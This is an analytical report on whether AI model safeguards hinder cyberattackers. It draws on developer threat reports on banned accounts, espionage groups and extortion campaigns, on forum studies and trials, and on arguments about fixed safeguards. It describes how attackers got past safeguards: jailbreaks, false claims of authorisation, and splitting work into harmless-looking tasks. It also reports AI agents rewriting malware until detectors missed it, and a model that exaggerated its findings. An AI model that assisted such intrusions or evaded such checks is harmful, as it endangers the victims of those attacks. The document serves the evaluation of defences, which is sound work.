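Some attackers still risk using monitored models, which suggests that free models aren't good enough for everything they want to do. The Chinese user whom ChatGPT refused worked for an operation that already had DeepSeek and Qwen on its own machines, but the user kept using ChatGPT to edit reports, which exposed much of the operation to OpenAI. The criminal group GTG-50020 had stolen keys for several companies' models and still tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. Resellers also find customers who will pay for stolen access.

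The price of running a model does not explain this preference. AISI estimated that a long attempt at its simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

Reliability on long tasks is a more likely reason. In AISI's test, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. GLM-5.3 did better on a different set of tests by the security company Irregular, but AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks even once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. An attacker who has to step in whenever the model gets stuck may find a $46 run more expensive than an $85 one. Convenience probably matters too, since attackers can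 use a hosted model without powerful hardware or any setup.

The continuing demand for hosted models is fairly strong evidence that some attackers do not consider the free ones adequate substitutes, so restricting hosted models can still hinder those attackers. It is little help in estimating how many others have switched, because OpenAI and Anthropic see only the attackers who come to them. The evidence may also soon be out of date, since OpenAI published its case in February and Anthropic published its account of GTG-50020 in September, both before anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

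## What criminals have done with restricted models

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which Anthropic published in June 2026, analyzed 832 accounts that the company had banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that most of the users wanted help preparing attacks. Over the year, a growing share also wanted help inside networks they had already entered.

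### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic banned more than 832 accounts in that period. The researchers chose the accounts whose activity they knew well enough to match to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques and scored each user's risk from 0 to 100, adding points for how threatening the user appeared, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or potential damage.

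Malware development was among the most common uses, at 560 accounts (67.3%). This category includes custom scripts and tools for managing accounts automatically, so the 560 users did not necessarily all produce working malware. Only 54 users (6.5%) had Claude help them move between machines inside a victim's network. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. About 80% of all users had misused Claude Code, which can run commands as well as write them.

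The share of users at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Requests related to finding accounts on a victim's network became 8.9% more common and those related to automated data theft 6.2% more common, while those related to phishing became 8.6% less common. Technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of a user's risk score. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are moving towards more dangerous work without needing more skill.

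The risk score adds up points for how worrying a user's activity was, so someone who developed working malware but had no known victim can still score highly. That is sensible for a company deciding which accounts to investigate first, but it means the rise to 56.1% does not measure successful attacks.

### What a list of bans leaves out

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. To use an invented number, if the same 1,000 people misused a model in each half of the year, the developer could still record a rise because it got better at catching the more dangerous ones.

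| | People misusing the model | Banned in first half | Banned in second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 600 | 200 | 200 |
| Medium risk or higher | 400 | 100 | 250 |
| **Share at medium risk or higher** | **40%** | **33%** | **56%** |

In this case, the attackers have not changed. The developer catches 62.5% of the more dangerous users, up from 25%, so the published figures make an improvement in safety look like a growing threat. Anthropic's figures probably reflect both better detection and a real change in attackers, but the bans alone are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

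The 832 accounts do not show how much misuse Anthropic missed, because the data excludes accounts it never detected. The data also excludes people who gave up after a refusal or never tried Claude because they expected one, so the study cannot measure what the safeguards prevented. Each of the 832 accounts counts equally, whether Anthropic closed it after one afternoon or after a month of break-ins.

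The study probably also understates what the most capable attackers do, because they may deliberately avoid Anthropic's models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes this point in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

An independent sample of intrusions could give a rough estimate of Anthropic's detection rate. If investigators found 100 intrusions in which the attacker had used Claude, and Anthropic had already banned the accounts behind 30 of them, the estimate would be 30%. But investigators usually see what an attacker did to the victim's computers, which may not reveal which model was involved, if any.

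### Familiar attacks, done faster

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes an extortionist it calls GTG-2002 who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The extortionist stole data and threatened to publish it, rather than locking the victims' files as ransomware does. Claude helped carry out the intrusions, analysed the stolen financial records to suggest how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, and were occasionally higher.

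Anthropic banned the accounts and began building a classifier for this kind of activity. By then the attacker had stolen the data and sent demands, so the ban could protect only future victims. Anthropic does not report whether anyone paid.

The same report describes someone who sold AI-generated ransomware. Anthropic concludes that people with few technical skills can now develop ransomware that would once have taken years of training. A seller like this matters more than an ordinary novice because the customers don't need a model. A safeguard that stops 99 novices out of 100 may achieve little if the one who gets through sells a working product to the others.

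Two months later, OpenAI said that attackers were using its models to speed up familiar methods and had not gained novel offensive capabilities from them. That is consistent with Anthropic's cases, since stealing data and demanding money was not new. Google similarly reported that in the last quarter of 2025, AI made attackers more productive at reconnaissance, deceiving employees and developing malware.

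The Record's *Russian-speaking hackers used gen AI tools to compromise 600 firewalls, Amazon says* describes a "low-to-medium-skilled actor" who broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between mid-January and mid-February 2026. The attacker used several commercial AI services to plan attacks, automate scripts and manage the operation. The break-ins relied on weak security settings rather than advanced exploits.

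Amazon also found that the attacker had stolen password databases from several victims and tried to reach their backups, possibly in preparation for ransomware. But according to TechCentral.ie, whenever the attacker met strong defences, they moved on to an easier target. The AI services let a mediocre hacker attack far more organisations, compromising 600 firewalls, but did not make the hacker good enough to defeat a well-protected organisation.

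### The first zero-day attributed to AI

In May 2026 Google reported what it believed was the first zero-day exploit that an attacker had developed with AI. Well-known criminals were working together and planned to use it on many victims at once. The exploit used a flaw in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser, and it let an intruder who already had a valid password skip the second login check. Google reported the flaw to the vendor and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

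Google has "high confidence" that a model helped the criminals find the flaw and write the exploit. The code contained many explanatory comments like those in teaching materials, had a textbook layout typical of model output, and included a severity score that a model had apparently made up. The type of flaw was also consistent with AI involvement, since it came from a mistaken assumption about whom the program should trust. Conventional scanning tools tend to miss such mistakes, but language models are increasingly able to notice them.

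The comments and the invented score are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked for a script. Google does not believe the criminals used Gemini and has not identified the model they did use. It could have been an open-weight model, a jailbroken hosted model or a hosted model that did not flag the request as harmful. The case is therefore important evidence of what criminals can now do, but it reveals little about how well any particular safeguard works.

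The French-speaking hacktivist's WordPress exploit, from about the same time, is firmer evidence on both points because Anthropic could read the exchanges in which Claude helped develop it. Anthropic says the exploit worked against at least four websites. A restricted model had therefore helped at least one attacker exploit a previously undocumented flaw by the spring of 2026, although Anthropic says none of the attacks in its September report depended on a wholly new technique.

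### The ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing large amounts of data and threatening to leak it unless the victim pays. Anthropic's September report describes several groups of attackers, together labelled GTG-50014, that the company suspects are ShinyHunters affiliates. The groups used separate tools but followed much the same pattern, starting with stolen logins and ending with extortion or the sale of data.

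| Victim | What the attackers took or reached | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| Technology provider | More than a terabyte, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records | Not given |
| Airline | Systems holding tens of millions of passenger records | Not given |
| Online software provider | Data belonging to about 200 customer organisations, plus more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations | About 34 hours for the tokens |
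| Business software company | A large quantity of data | Hours from first access to theft |
| Another organisation | Full administrative control of its cloud systems | About three hours from one stolen credential |

Anthropic reports that AI agents did nearly all the work in the attack on the online software provider. In another breach, the attacker used Claude to understand unfamiliar systems and build tools for copying data, and obtained data from thousands of the victim's customers. Across the cases in the report, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money. Attackers often left the steps between to the model and may not have understood the systems they stole from.

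These thefts are serious, but it is hard to measure uplift from them. ShinyHunters was stealing data on a large scale before it had AI agents, and Anthropic gives no comparable times for the group's earlier breaches. Going from a stolen credential to full control in three hours is fast, but a skilled intruder with good scripts might sometimes manage it too, though probably not against dozens of organisations in parallel.

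Anthropic says it banned the affiliates' accounts, took steps to detect them if they returned, and worked with victims and the authorities. It does not say when it banned the accounts or how long each had been active. The safeguards evidently did not prevent the thefts in the table. Banning the group's own accounts may also have had limited effect, since one affiliate was using a key stolen from a victim.

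The affiliates used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos in any of the report's hacking cases, which it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. This is a good sign for the stricter safeguards, but the public could use Fable for only about nine weeks of that period, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

### What ordinary criminals get out of AI

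Developers publish their most notable cases, and Anthropic says those in its September report are not typical. The best independent evidence on ordinary criminals comes from *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026). The three university researchers studied 97,895 discussions about AI on underground forums, from the month of ChatGPT's release to December 2025. They used software to sort the discussions by topic and read about 3,200 closely. They later added a sample that runs to July 2026.

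Users of cybercrime forums showed plenty of interest in AI, but there was little sign that it had turned beginners into capable hackers. Experienced programmers saved time on ordinary coding, much as they would in a legitimate job. Beginners struggled to spot mistakes in a model's code or to explain what they wanted, and most could get further with the ready-made scripts already circulating on the forums. The clearest gains were in spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, which were already heavily automated.

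The forums also contain many complaints about safeguards from users who, unlike Anthropic or OpenAI, have no reason to make the safeguards look good. From late 2024, users had increasing trouble finding working jailbreaks, and most lasted only a few days or a week. Many asked for help evading bans or for cheap accounts to get around usage limits. Some switched to open-weight models, where jailbreaks keep working because nobody updates the downloaded copy, but found these models slower and less useful. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards make large-scale criminal use harder, even though individuals can often get around them.

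However, refusals only partly explain the beginners' difficulties, and perhaps were not even the main cause. Beginners also reported little success with "dark AI", products that criminals advertise as having no restrictions. The apparent developers of one such product admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot that anyone could reproduce. Some of these products used weak models, so a strong model without safeguards might have helped more.

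A controlled experiment supports this. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran it for AISI at the research organisation RAND and reported it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. They gave 157 people three simulated attacks to complete and let half of them use leading models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical skills. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI.

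Most of the differences were not statistically significant, but each group had so few participants that the trial could have missed a real effect. AI seemed to help novices most with the first steps, perhaps because it gave them enough knowledge or confidence to keep going.

Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those, about a fifth of everyone with access, had to follow up three or more times, which slowed them down. But the trial compared people with AI to people without it and had no group using the same models without safeguards, so it cannot show how many more attacks the novices would have completed if the models had never refused. The trial also ended in January 2026, before the large improvements in hacking ability that AISI measured that spring.

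Security companies disagree about how far the criminal market for AI tools has developed. Google reported in late 2025 that the underground trade had matured and made it easier for less skilled attackers to get started. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) found that attackers mainly use AI to speed up routine tasks and have not adopted fully autonomous hacking as expected. The findings may differ partly because some reports look at what sellers offer rather than what buyers achieve. Sophos, for example, describes a wide range of criminal products marketed as using AI but has not checked whether they work as advertised.

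Data on actual breaches is harder to interpret. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found ransomware in 48% of breaches, but payouts were shrinking and many victims refused to pay, so attackers who use AI to rob more companies will not necessarily earn proportionally more. According to Mishcon de Reya, 31% of breaches began with software flaws, up from 20% a year earlier. AI could have contributed to that increase, but so could many other things, and the incidents all took place before November 2025.

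Verizon's findings on AI are also less independent than they look, because some come from Anthropic's study of banned accounts. According to CGTN (2026), Verizon believed AI was mainly helping attackers automate techniques that defenders already knew how to detect. theCUBE Research reports that fewer than 2.5% of the observations of AI-assisted malware work involved less common techniques with few existing examples. Verizon warned that its assessment might already be out of date. The NCSC's report of a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 is some reason to take that warning seriously.

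### Filtering out the unskilled or catching the careless

This evidence may mean that safeguards filter out unskilled attackers. Forum users cannot find jailbreaks that last, novices in the RAND trial lost time to refusals, and FAR.AI's tests suggest that copied jailbreaks would rarely have worked on the best-protected models in July. If so, the published cases are exceptions, and far more people gave up without leaving a record.

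The other interpretation is that safeguards mostly catch careless criminals. GTG-2002 kept a file of instructions for Claude that listed preferred attack methods and falsely claimed authorisation. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates left a server address and several access codes exposed. People who make such mistakes are easier to investigate and identify, so they may be overrepresented in developers' reports. More careful criminals could be using the same models and hiding their activity better, or using open-weight models that no developer monitors.

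The first reading does not easily explain the firewall campaign, in which someone with modest skills got enough help from commercial AI services to attack hundreds of organisations. The second does not easily explain why forum users complain about refusals and expired jailbreaks as well as bans. Persistence may matter more than skill. Safeguards seem fairly good at discouraging people who want quick results, many of whom would have achieved little anyway, but much less effective against those who keep trying or can steal another key.

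Banning persistent criminals is more useful the earlier it happens. Anthropic could show how quickly it bans them, without revealing its detection methods, by publishing the typical time between the first harmful request and the ban for each group of banned accounts, along with the number of known victims during that time. If both figures fell over time, that would be much better evidence of protection than a growing list of closed accounts.

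## Whether restrictions stop well-resourced groups

If safeguards mainly discourage people who want quick results, they should have the least effect on state-backed groups, which can be patient. Anthropic has published three espionage cases that partly test this, although one of the groups may not have been well resourced.

### The campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the earliest case. A group that the company calls GTG-1002 targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It attributes the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, as SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) notes, but Anthropic's report does not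 give the evidence for this.

The operators falsely claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and gave Claude Code small tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the person spent five to twenty minutes on review. Review took about 3 to 6% as long as Claude's work, so one operator could in principle have supervised many intrusions at once.

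The real saving was probably smaller, because the operators had to check all of Claude's output, which often exaggerated its findings. It included passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. This was a flaw in the model rather than a safeguard, and a better model would reduce it. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools, which suggests that Claude gave it speed and scale more than new techniques.

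The operators' false story worked long enough for them to launch the attacks, but their sustained activity led Anthropic to detect the campaign in mid-September 2025. At its peak, the system made several requests a second, far faster than any person could type. Anthropic spent the next ten days investigating, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. It does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how long the group worked unnoticed.

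The bans may also have come too late for some victims. Anthropic found evidence that the group had given other teams its access to victims' networks for longer-term operations. Closing the group's accounts would not have removed that access, and the other teams may not have needed Claude to use it.

### GTG-20006

The second group spied mainly on Ukraine and its European supporters. Anthropic identified more than 20 targets, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and makers of military drones. It describes its attribution as consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group that the American and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. That wording is weaker than the "high confidence" it expressed about GTG-1002. As evidence, it cites that one operator speaks Russian and that the group's methods and targets fit Russian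 state espionage.

The group copied mail from at least eight organisations and exported whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa, and it broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels to reach people who were harder to attack directly.

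Claude helped at every stage of the operation, and people intervened mainly to adjust the automated workflows. Anthropic does not say when the operation began or when the company first noticed it. Microsoft published an account of the hotel Wi-Fi method in July 2026, so at least one other company had found part of the operation by then.

For defenders, the most important part of the case is that GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products could recognise its malware and, if they could, alter and retest it until they no longer did. Security companies study malware they have caught and distribute a signature, a description that lets their products recognise the same code elsewhere. The attacker's programmers used to have to rebuild the tool in response.

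This example uses invented numbers to show how AI agents can shift work from attackers to defenders. Suppose that malware works for 20 days before defenders can recognise it, and that the attacker's programmers need 10 days to rebuild it. The attacker has working malware for 20 days out of every 30, or 67% of the time, and the defenders have to analyse about 12 versions a year. If AI agents rebuild it in half a day, the attacker has working malware 98% of the time, and the defenders have to analyse almost 18 versions a year, nearly 50% more. The attacker's programmers also gain about 120 days a year for other projects.

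Anthropic says only that, "at least in theory", capable attackers can now outpace defenders by rewriting their malware. Rewriting works against signatures because they depend on what the code looks like. Defenders can also look for suspicious behaviour that rewriting does not hide, such as an unfamiliar device joining an account or a sudden export of an entire mailbox.

Anthropic's policy for Fable prohibits help with evading detection, but GTG-20006 used other Claude models, whose safeguards were evidently too weak to stop this work.

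### GTG-10007

The third group shows how hard it can be to tell a state operation from something smaller. Its operators spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were undergraduates studying computing and communications. One of them had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another.

Anthropic calls this a sustained espionage operation and says that the group's automated collection of public documents matched the priorities of state intelligence, but it does not name a government sponsor. The students may have been contractors, recruits in training or ambitious amateurs hoping to sell what they found. The group's choice of victims doesn't settle which they were. Its automated systems targeted organisations around the world, but according to Anthropic, the operators did hands-on work only against victims inside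 China.

The attackers targeted about 50 organisations. They took hundreds of megabytes of student data from an education company, gained the ability to alter a retailer's live systems, and retrieved citizens' names, telephone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

The group's research into software flaws is more worrying than these thefts. Claude agents searched for flaws around the clock, even while the operators were away. They found several previously unknown flaws in a major product that companies use to detect intruders, and the operators confirmed them in their own laboratory. One workflow aimed at network equipment produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic does not say how many of these proved real, but the wider effort produced working exploits for several families of network and security equipment.

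| Group | Targets | Confirmed results | Duration | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | About 30 companies and agencies in several countries | A handful of intrusions | Start unknown; ten days of investigation and bans after detection | Mid-September 2025 |
| GTG-20006 | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Mail from at least eight organisations; drone technology; over 300,000 identity records | Unknown | Date unknown; disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 |
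| GTG-10007 | About 50 organisations worldwide | Data from a company and a government agency; access to a retailer; several unknown flaws | At least a month | Date unknown; disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 |

Safeguards did not stop any of these groups from getting the help they wanted. After the first case, Anthropic improved its classifiers and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. GTG-10007 still ran teams of Claude agents in much the same way, and Anthropic says this method has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated. The improvements did not end the method, though some of the later activity may have begun before they took effect.

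### What Google has seen

Google has a wider view than Anthropic in one respect. It can read what attackers ask Gemini, and its Mandiant staff also investigate break-ins where the attacker used someone else's model or none. Google published its findings up to the summer in *From Prompting to Autonomy* on 8 September 2026. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* lists several of the groups involved:

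| Google's name | Linked to | Reported use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Basin Castle | China | Profiling important targets, translating deceptive messages, writing malware and solving problems after a break-in |
| Ravine Castle (APT24) | China | Gemini at every stage of an attack, and for propaganda |
| Calanque Ion (APT42) | Iran | Finding targets' email addresses and writing believable messages in local languages |
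| Midnight Neptune (UNC1069) | North Korea | Several stages of cryptocurrency theft |

Well-resourced groups have mostly used AI to help with work they already did, and their more ambitious projects were still in development. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a China-linked group that tried to use Gemini to design an automated system for testing and attacking networks. Another group queried several models while building a similar system. If one refused, the group could try the next, and each model's developer would see only part of the project.

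Google disables the accounts and projects it identifies, but it cannot do this to UNC6508, a China-linked group whose AI models Google found running inside victims' cloud systems. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the group attacked American medical facilities and ran a local model, so no AI developer could intervene. The title quotes John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst. If he is right, counting the groups that use AI is no longer informative, and researchers would learn more by measuring how much AI helps them.

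*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that Google reported on 16 November. The system combined leading commercial models with models running locally to turn newly published patches into attacks and launch them without human involvement. Google did not name a group or a state. Its evidence for the attackers' language is Russian text in their files, which another group could have planted. The attackers' interest in French media, entertainment and education websites doesn't point clearly to a government either.

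The same report, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026), has firmer evidence on spies. It says suspected Chinese espionage groups have been trying out open-source attack agents, and one group is building its own. Google says these tools "trade stealth for velocity". They leave a lot of traffic and traces of code, which makes them easier for defenders to catch. This is a drawback for spies who hope to stay hidden for years, and it may limit how much they rely on agents for now, although Google expects the tools to become stealthier.

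### Why Anthropic found no hacking cases on Fable or Mythos

Anthropic found no malicious activity on its Fable or Mythos models in the hacking cases it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It mentions the models' strict safeguards when reporting this, but the absence has at least five possible explanations, and several could be true at once.

Even if Fable 5's safeguards did nothing, its short availability could explain an absence of notable hacking cases involving it. The public could use the model for about 66 days of the nine months, from 9 to 12 June and from 1 July to the end of August. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose Anthropic would normally uncover eight notable hacking cases in nine months, spread evenly, and half of the attackers would choose Fable if it had no special safeguards. Anthropic should then expect 8 × 66/274 × 0.5 = 0.96 Fable cases. If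 the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none is *e*^−0.96, or about 38%. If a typical case also takes a month to detect, the chance rises to 59%.

Anthropic's finding appears in a report on selected cases that the company says are not typical. If the finding also covered everyday misuse, the calculation would come out differently. Anthropic banned at least 832 accounts for hacking in the year to March 2026, or more than two a day. At that rate it would ban about 150 in 66 days, so finding none on a popular model would be strong evidence that the safeguards work.

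The June suspension explains little by itself, because it removed only 18 days, about a fifth of the time that Fable would otherwise have been available. It may also have discouraged attackers from building their systems around a model that could suddenly become unavailable, though there is no direct evidence of that.

Attackers choose the method that works with the least money and effort, and some groups evidently did not need Anthropic's best model. GTG-10007 found unknown flaws in a major security product without Fable or Mythos. GTG-20006 stole government mail largely by deceiving people, and GTG-1002 broke into several organisations with a model from 2025. These cases strongly support that explanation, but it doesn't cover every group, since the criminal group GTG-50020 went to great lengths to reach an unreleased Claude model.

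Fable resisted attack much better than Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's tests, so the safeguards probably turned some attackers away. Anthropic found no hacking cases involving Fable or Mythos. Lack of access does not fully explain this, because Anthropic did find one case of illicit distillation, in which an organisation broke the rules and obtained answers from one of these models. This is modest evidence that something specific to hacking made a difference, and the cyber classifiers are an obvious candidate.

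Fable's fallback to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, complicates the count because an attacker who chose Fable but received help from Opus might appear in the records as an Opus user. The safeguards would have denied this attacker Fable's extra ability, but the attacker would still have received help from Claude.

A careful intelligence service might avoid detection by using a stolen account and making only a few unremarkable requests. Anthropic screens all Fable traffic for hacking, so hiding would be harder there than on an older model, but requests that get past the classifiers may also escape later review. In June, a Chinese-linked group was reportedly suspected of having used the Fable bypass, but this remains unconfirmed.

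Data from victims cannot show whether restrictions stop well-resourced groups either. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of 8 per month in 2025. Fable was on sale during the rise, but so were other capable models, and an exploit does not usually show which model was used to help write it.

Fable's short availability and the adequacy of older models are together enough to explain why no Fable cases were found. The safeguards probably contributed too, but the lack of cases is weak evidence of how much. Under the same invented assumptions, if the safeguards had no effect, the chance of finding no Fable cases by the end of 2026 would be only about 6%. An absence lasting that long would be hard to attribute to chance, though attackers could still be using other models or avoiding detection.

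### The case that fixed safeguards fail

Some researchers think developers are relying on the wrong kind of protection. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding et al., 2026) argues that a shortage of skilled attackers used to protect most organisations. Tailored attacks took an expert weeks or months, so attackers reserved them for valuable targets and used crude automated tools on everyone else. AI agents can make tailored attacks cheap enough to use on thousands of ordinary victims.

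Under these conditions, an attack can fail nearly every time and still be profitable. If an attempt costs $2 and a success brings in $10,000, the attacker breaks even with one success in 5,000 attempts. The kind of errors that slowed GTG-1002 matter much less to an attacker who can move on to the next target.

Zhuo and colleagues go through the main safeguards and give a reason why each falls short:

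- **Filtering the training data** removes examples of attacks but leaves the general ability to reason about code, which is enough to work out new ones.
- **Training a model to refuse** fails against new jailbreaks, and attackers can cheaply undo it if they have the model's weights.
- **Altering the model's internal representations** to suppress harmful behaviour may not work in situations that the developer never tested.
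- **Filtering requests and answers** can miss a harmful project made up of harmless-looking steps.
- **Restricting access** stops working once a comparable model leaks or someone publishes one.

The three espionage cases support much of this. GTG-1002 divided its work into innocuous tasks, and UNC6508 ran a model that no developer could monitor. The argument about ability has also become stronger since the paper appeared in February. The best result it lists for CyberGym, the test of handling real software flaws, is 28.9%, but by July GPT-5.6 with its safeguards off was solving more than 80% of the tasks.

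But Zhuo and colleagues consider a criminal who wants to make money from as many victims as possible, and they explicitly do not assume that this attacker has the capabilities of a state. Part of their argument applies even more strongly to governments, which can afford experts and their own computers. The economic part applies less well, because a spy who wants the plans of one particular drone cannot make up for failure by robbing 5,000 other companies, and each failed attempt may alert the target.

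The word "fixed" also describes some safeguards better than others. Nobody can update the refusals in a downloaded model, but developers keep changing the classifiers on hosted ones. For example, OpenAI repaired its safeguards after each round of AISI's jailbreaks. AISI then found more, so the example does not disprove the sceptics' view, but each repair forced AISI to look for new jailbreaks.

Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build their own hacking agents to find out how attacks will happen before attackers carry them out. They propose tests that cover a whole intrusion, agents trained specifically to find flaws in real software, and rules that confine those agents to monitored test networks. Developers would then transfer what the agents learn to models that can only defend. The proposal is compatible with misuse safeguards and depends on strong access controls, because a stolen hacking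 agent would be very useful to an attacker.

### What cost, delay and exposure are worth

The sceptics' argument is strongest against the claim that safeguards can deny a capability to everyone. A developer can defend a more modest claim with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers write them for railways and nuclear plants. For safeguards against hacking, the argument could run as follows:

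1. Specify the attackers and the harm they might do with the model.
2. Use red-teaming to estimate how much time, money and skill they need to get past the safeguards, including the work of replacing banned accounts.
3. Estimate how many would make that effort, and what the others could achieve with a different tool.
4. Estimate how quickly the developer would detect the successful ones, and how much harm they could do first.
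5. Decide whether the remaining harm is acceptable, and repeat the assessment when new tests show that an estimate was wrong.

The existence of a jailbreak is only part of the evidence on whether a safeguard reduces harm. A safeguard that experts can break in six hours might still reduce harm considerably if most attackers have only an hour to spare and the developer detects the others within a day.

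Restrictions are less likely to stop a state-backed group. Six hours, or even six weeks, of specialists' work is a small part of an intelligence service's budget. Google found that average prices for stolen AI accounts had more than doubled in 2026 as demand rose, according to Mitchell, but a government can afford the increase. A safety case that covers these attackers therefore has to rest mainly on delay and exposure.

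Delaying an attack helps if the target installs a patch in the meantime. It helps much less against a group that can exploit another flaw instead, and GTG-10007 was building a private collection of exploits for such cases.

Exposing the attackers worked best in the three cases. Anthropic learned what GTG-20006 wanted to know about Ukrainian drones, how its malware worked and which organisations it had stolen from. It traced two members of GTG-10007 to a university course and knew about one student's job interviews. Investigators of an ordinary break-in rarely learn that much about the people responsible. Anthropic passed intelligence to the authorities and published technical details that can help other defenders recognise the same attackers.

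An exposed group may have to replace its servers, malware and methods, though automated rebuilding makes at least the malware easier to replace. A sponsor can also replace two exposed students more easily than it can replace a senior officer. Knowing how long each group's operations stopped after Anthropic acted would be useful, but a developer can rarely see that for itself.

A ban may have no effect on something the attacker has already built. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a case from the same Anthropic report, in which a consultant working with Mali's intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic closed the account. Malware and exploits can also keep working after an account is closed.

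Exposure also depends on attackers continuing to use hosted models, and stricter refusals may drive them away. If a group can run a good open-weight model, it might occasionally be better to keep watching its account for a few days than to refuse everything at once. This would be hard to justify if the account was attacking a hospital. Anthropic first responded in 2025 by banning accounts as it identified them.

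### How to measure the effect

A randomised trial could separate the effect of the safeguards from the effect of the model. Experienced penetration testers would stand in for a capable group and attack simulated networks with active defenders. One arm of the trial would use a leading model with safeguards on, another would use the same model with safeguards off, and a third would have only open-weight models and ordinary tools.

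Suppose 60% of attacks succeed with the model's safeguards off, 45% with them on, and 40% with the alternatives. The unrestricted model then raises the success rate by 20 percentage points over the alternatives, and the safeguards remove 15 of those points, or three-quarters of the uplift. If 60% also succeeded with the safeguards on, the safeguards would not have reduced these attackers' success rate, however often the model refused requests. The researchers should also record how long each attack took and how often the defenders or the developer noticed, because safeguards can slow or expose attackers without changing how many attacks succeed.

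Finding enough participants would be the main difficulty. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 45%, the trial would need about 170 people in each group, or roughly 510 in all. That is more than three times the size of the RAND trial, which included many novices. Repeat attempts by the same people would help, but less than the same number of attempts by new participants.

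Two published studies each supply part of this design. The RAND trial used people but had no group with the safeguards off. OpenAI's CyberGym tests compared safeguards on and off, but they used an automated agent on isolated tasks, not a human team that could change its plan or switch models as a state-backed group would.

A developer could study real users by introducing a new filter in stages. It would switch the filter on for a randomly chosen set of accounts first and for the others some weeks later, then compare how much harmful work each set completed. Developers often release software gradually anyway, so this need not leave anyone with weaker protection than they would otherwise have had. Three precautions would matter:

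- **Keep linked accounts together.** Otherwise an attacker whom the filter blocks on one account could continue on another, and the comparison would overstate the benefit.
- **Use the same later review for both sets.** If the new filter also helps the developer find abusers, it could make the protected accounts look worse.
- **Follow the victims.** A fall in harmful requests might mean only that attackers had moved to another company's model, so the developer would need data from investigators of real intrusions.

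Such a study could work for common criminals, since Anthropic bans hundreds of them. State-backed groups are too few for a meaningful comparison. If three used the service in a year, chance alone could put all three in the same set. Developers would instead have to study each case in detail, recording when the first harmful request arrived, when they noticed it, what the group had stolen by then, and how long the group took to resume work elsewhere.

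Events in 2026 also created some natural experiments, but weak ones. When Anthropic suspended Fable for 18 days in June, it could have checked whether suspicious users moved to Opus or left. But it suspended everyone at once, so there was no comparison group, and few attackers can have come to depend on the model in the three days before the suspension. In September, Fable 5.1 began letting all users search source code for flaws. The model itself changed on the same day, so a later rise in serious misuse would not clearly show what the old restriction had prevented. Changing one safeguard at a time without changing the model would give much clearer evidence.
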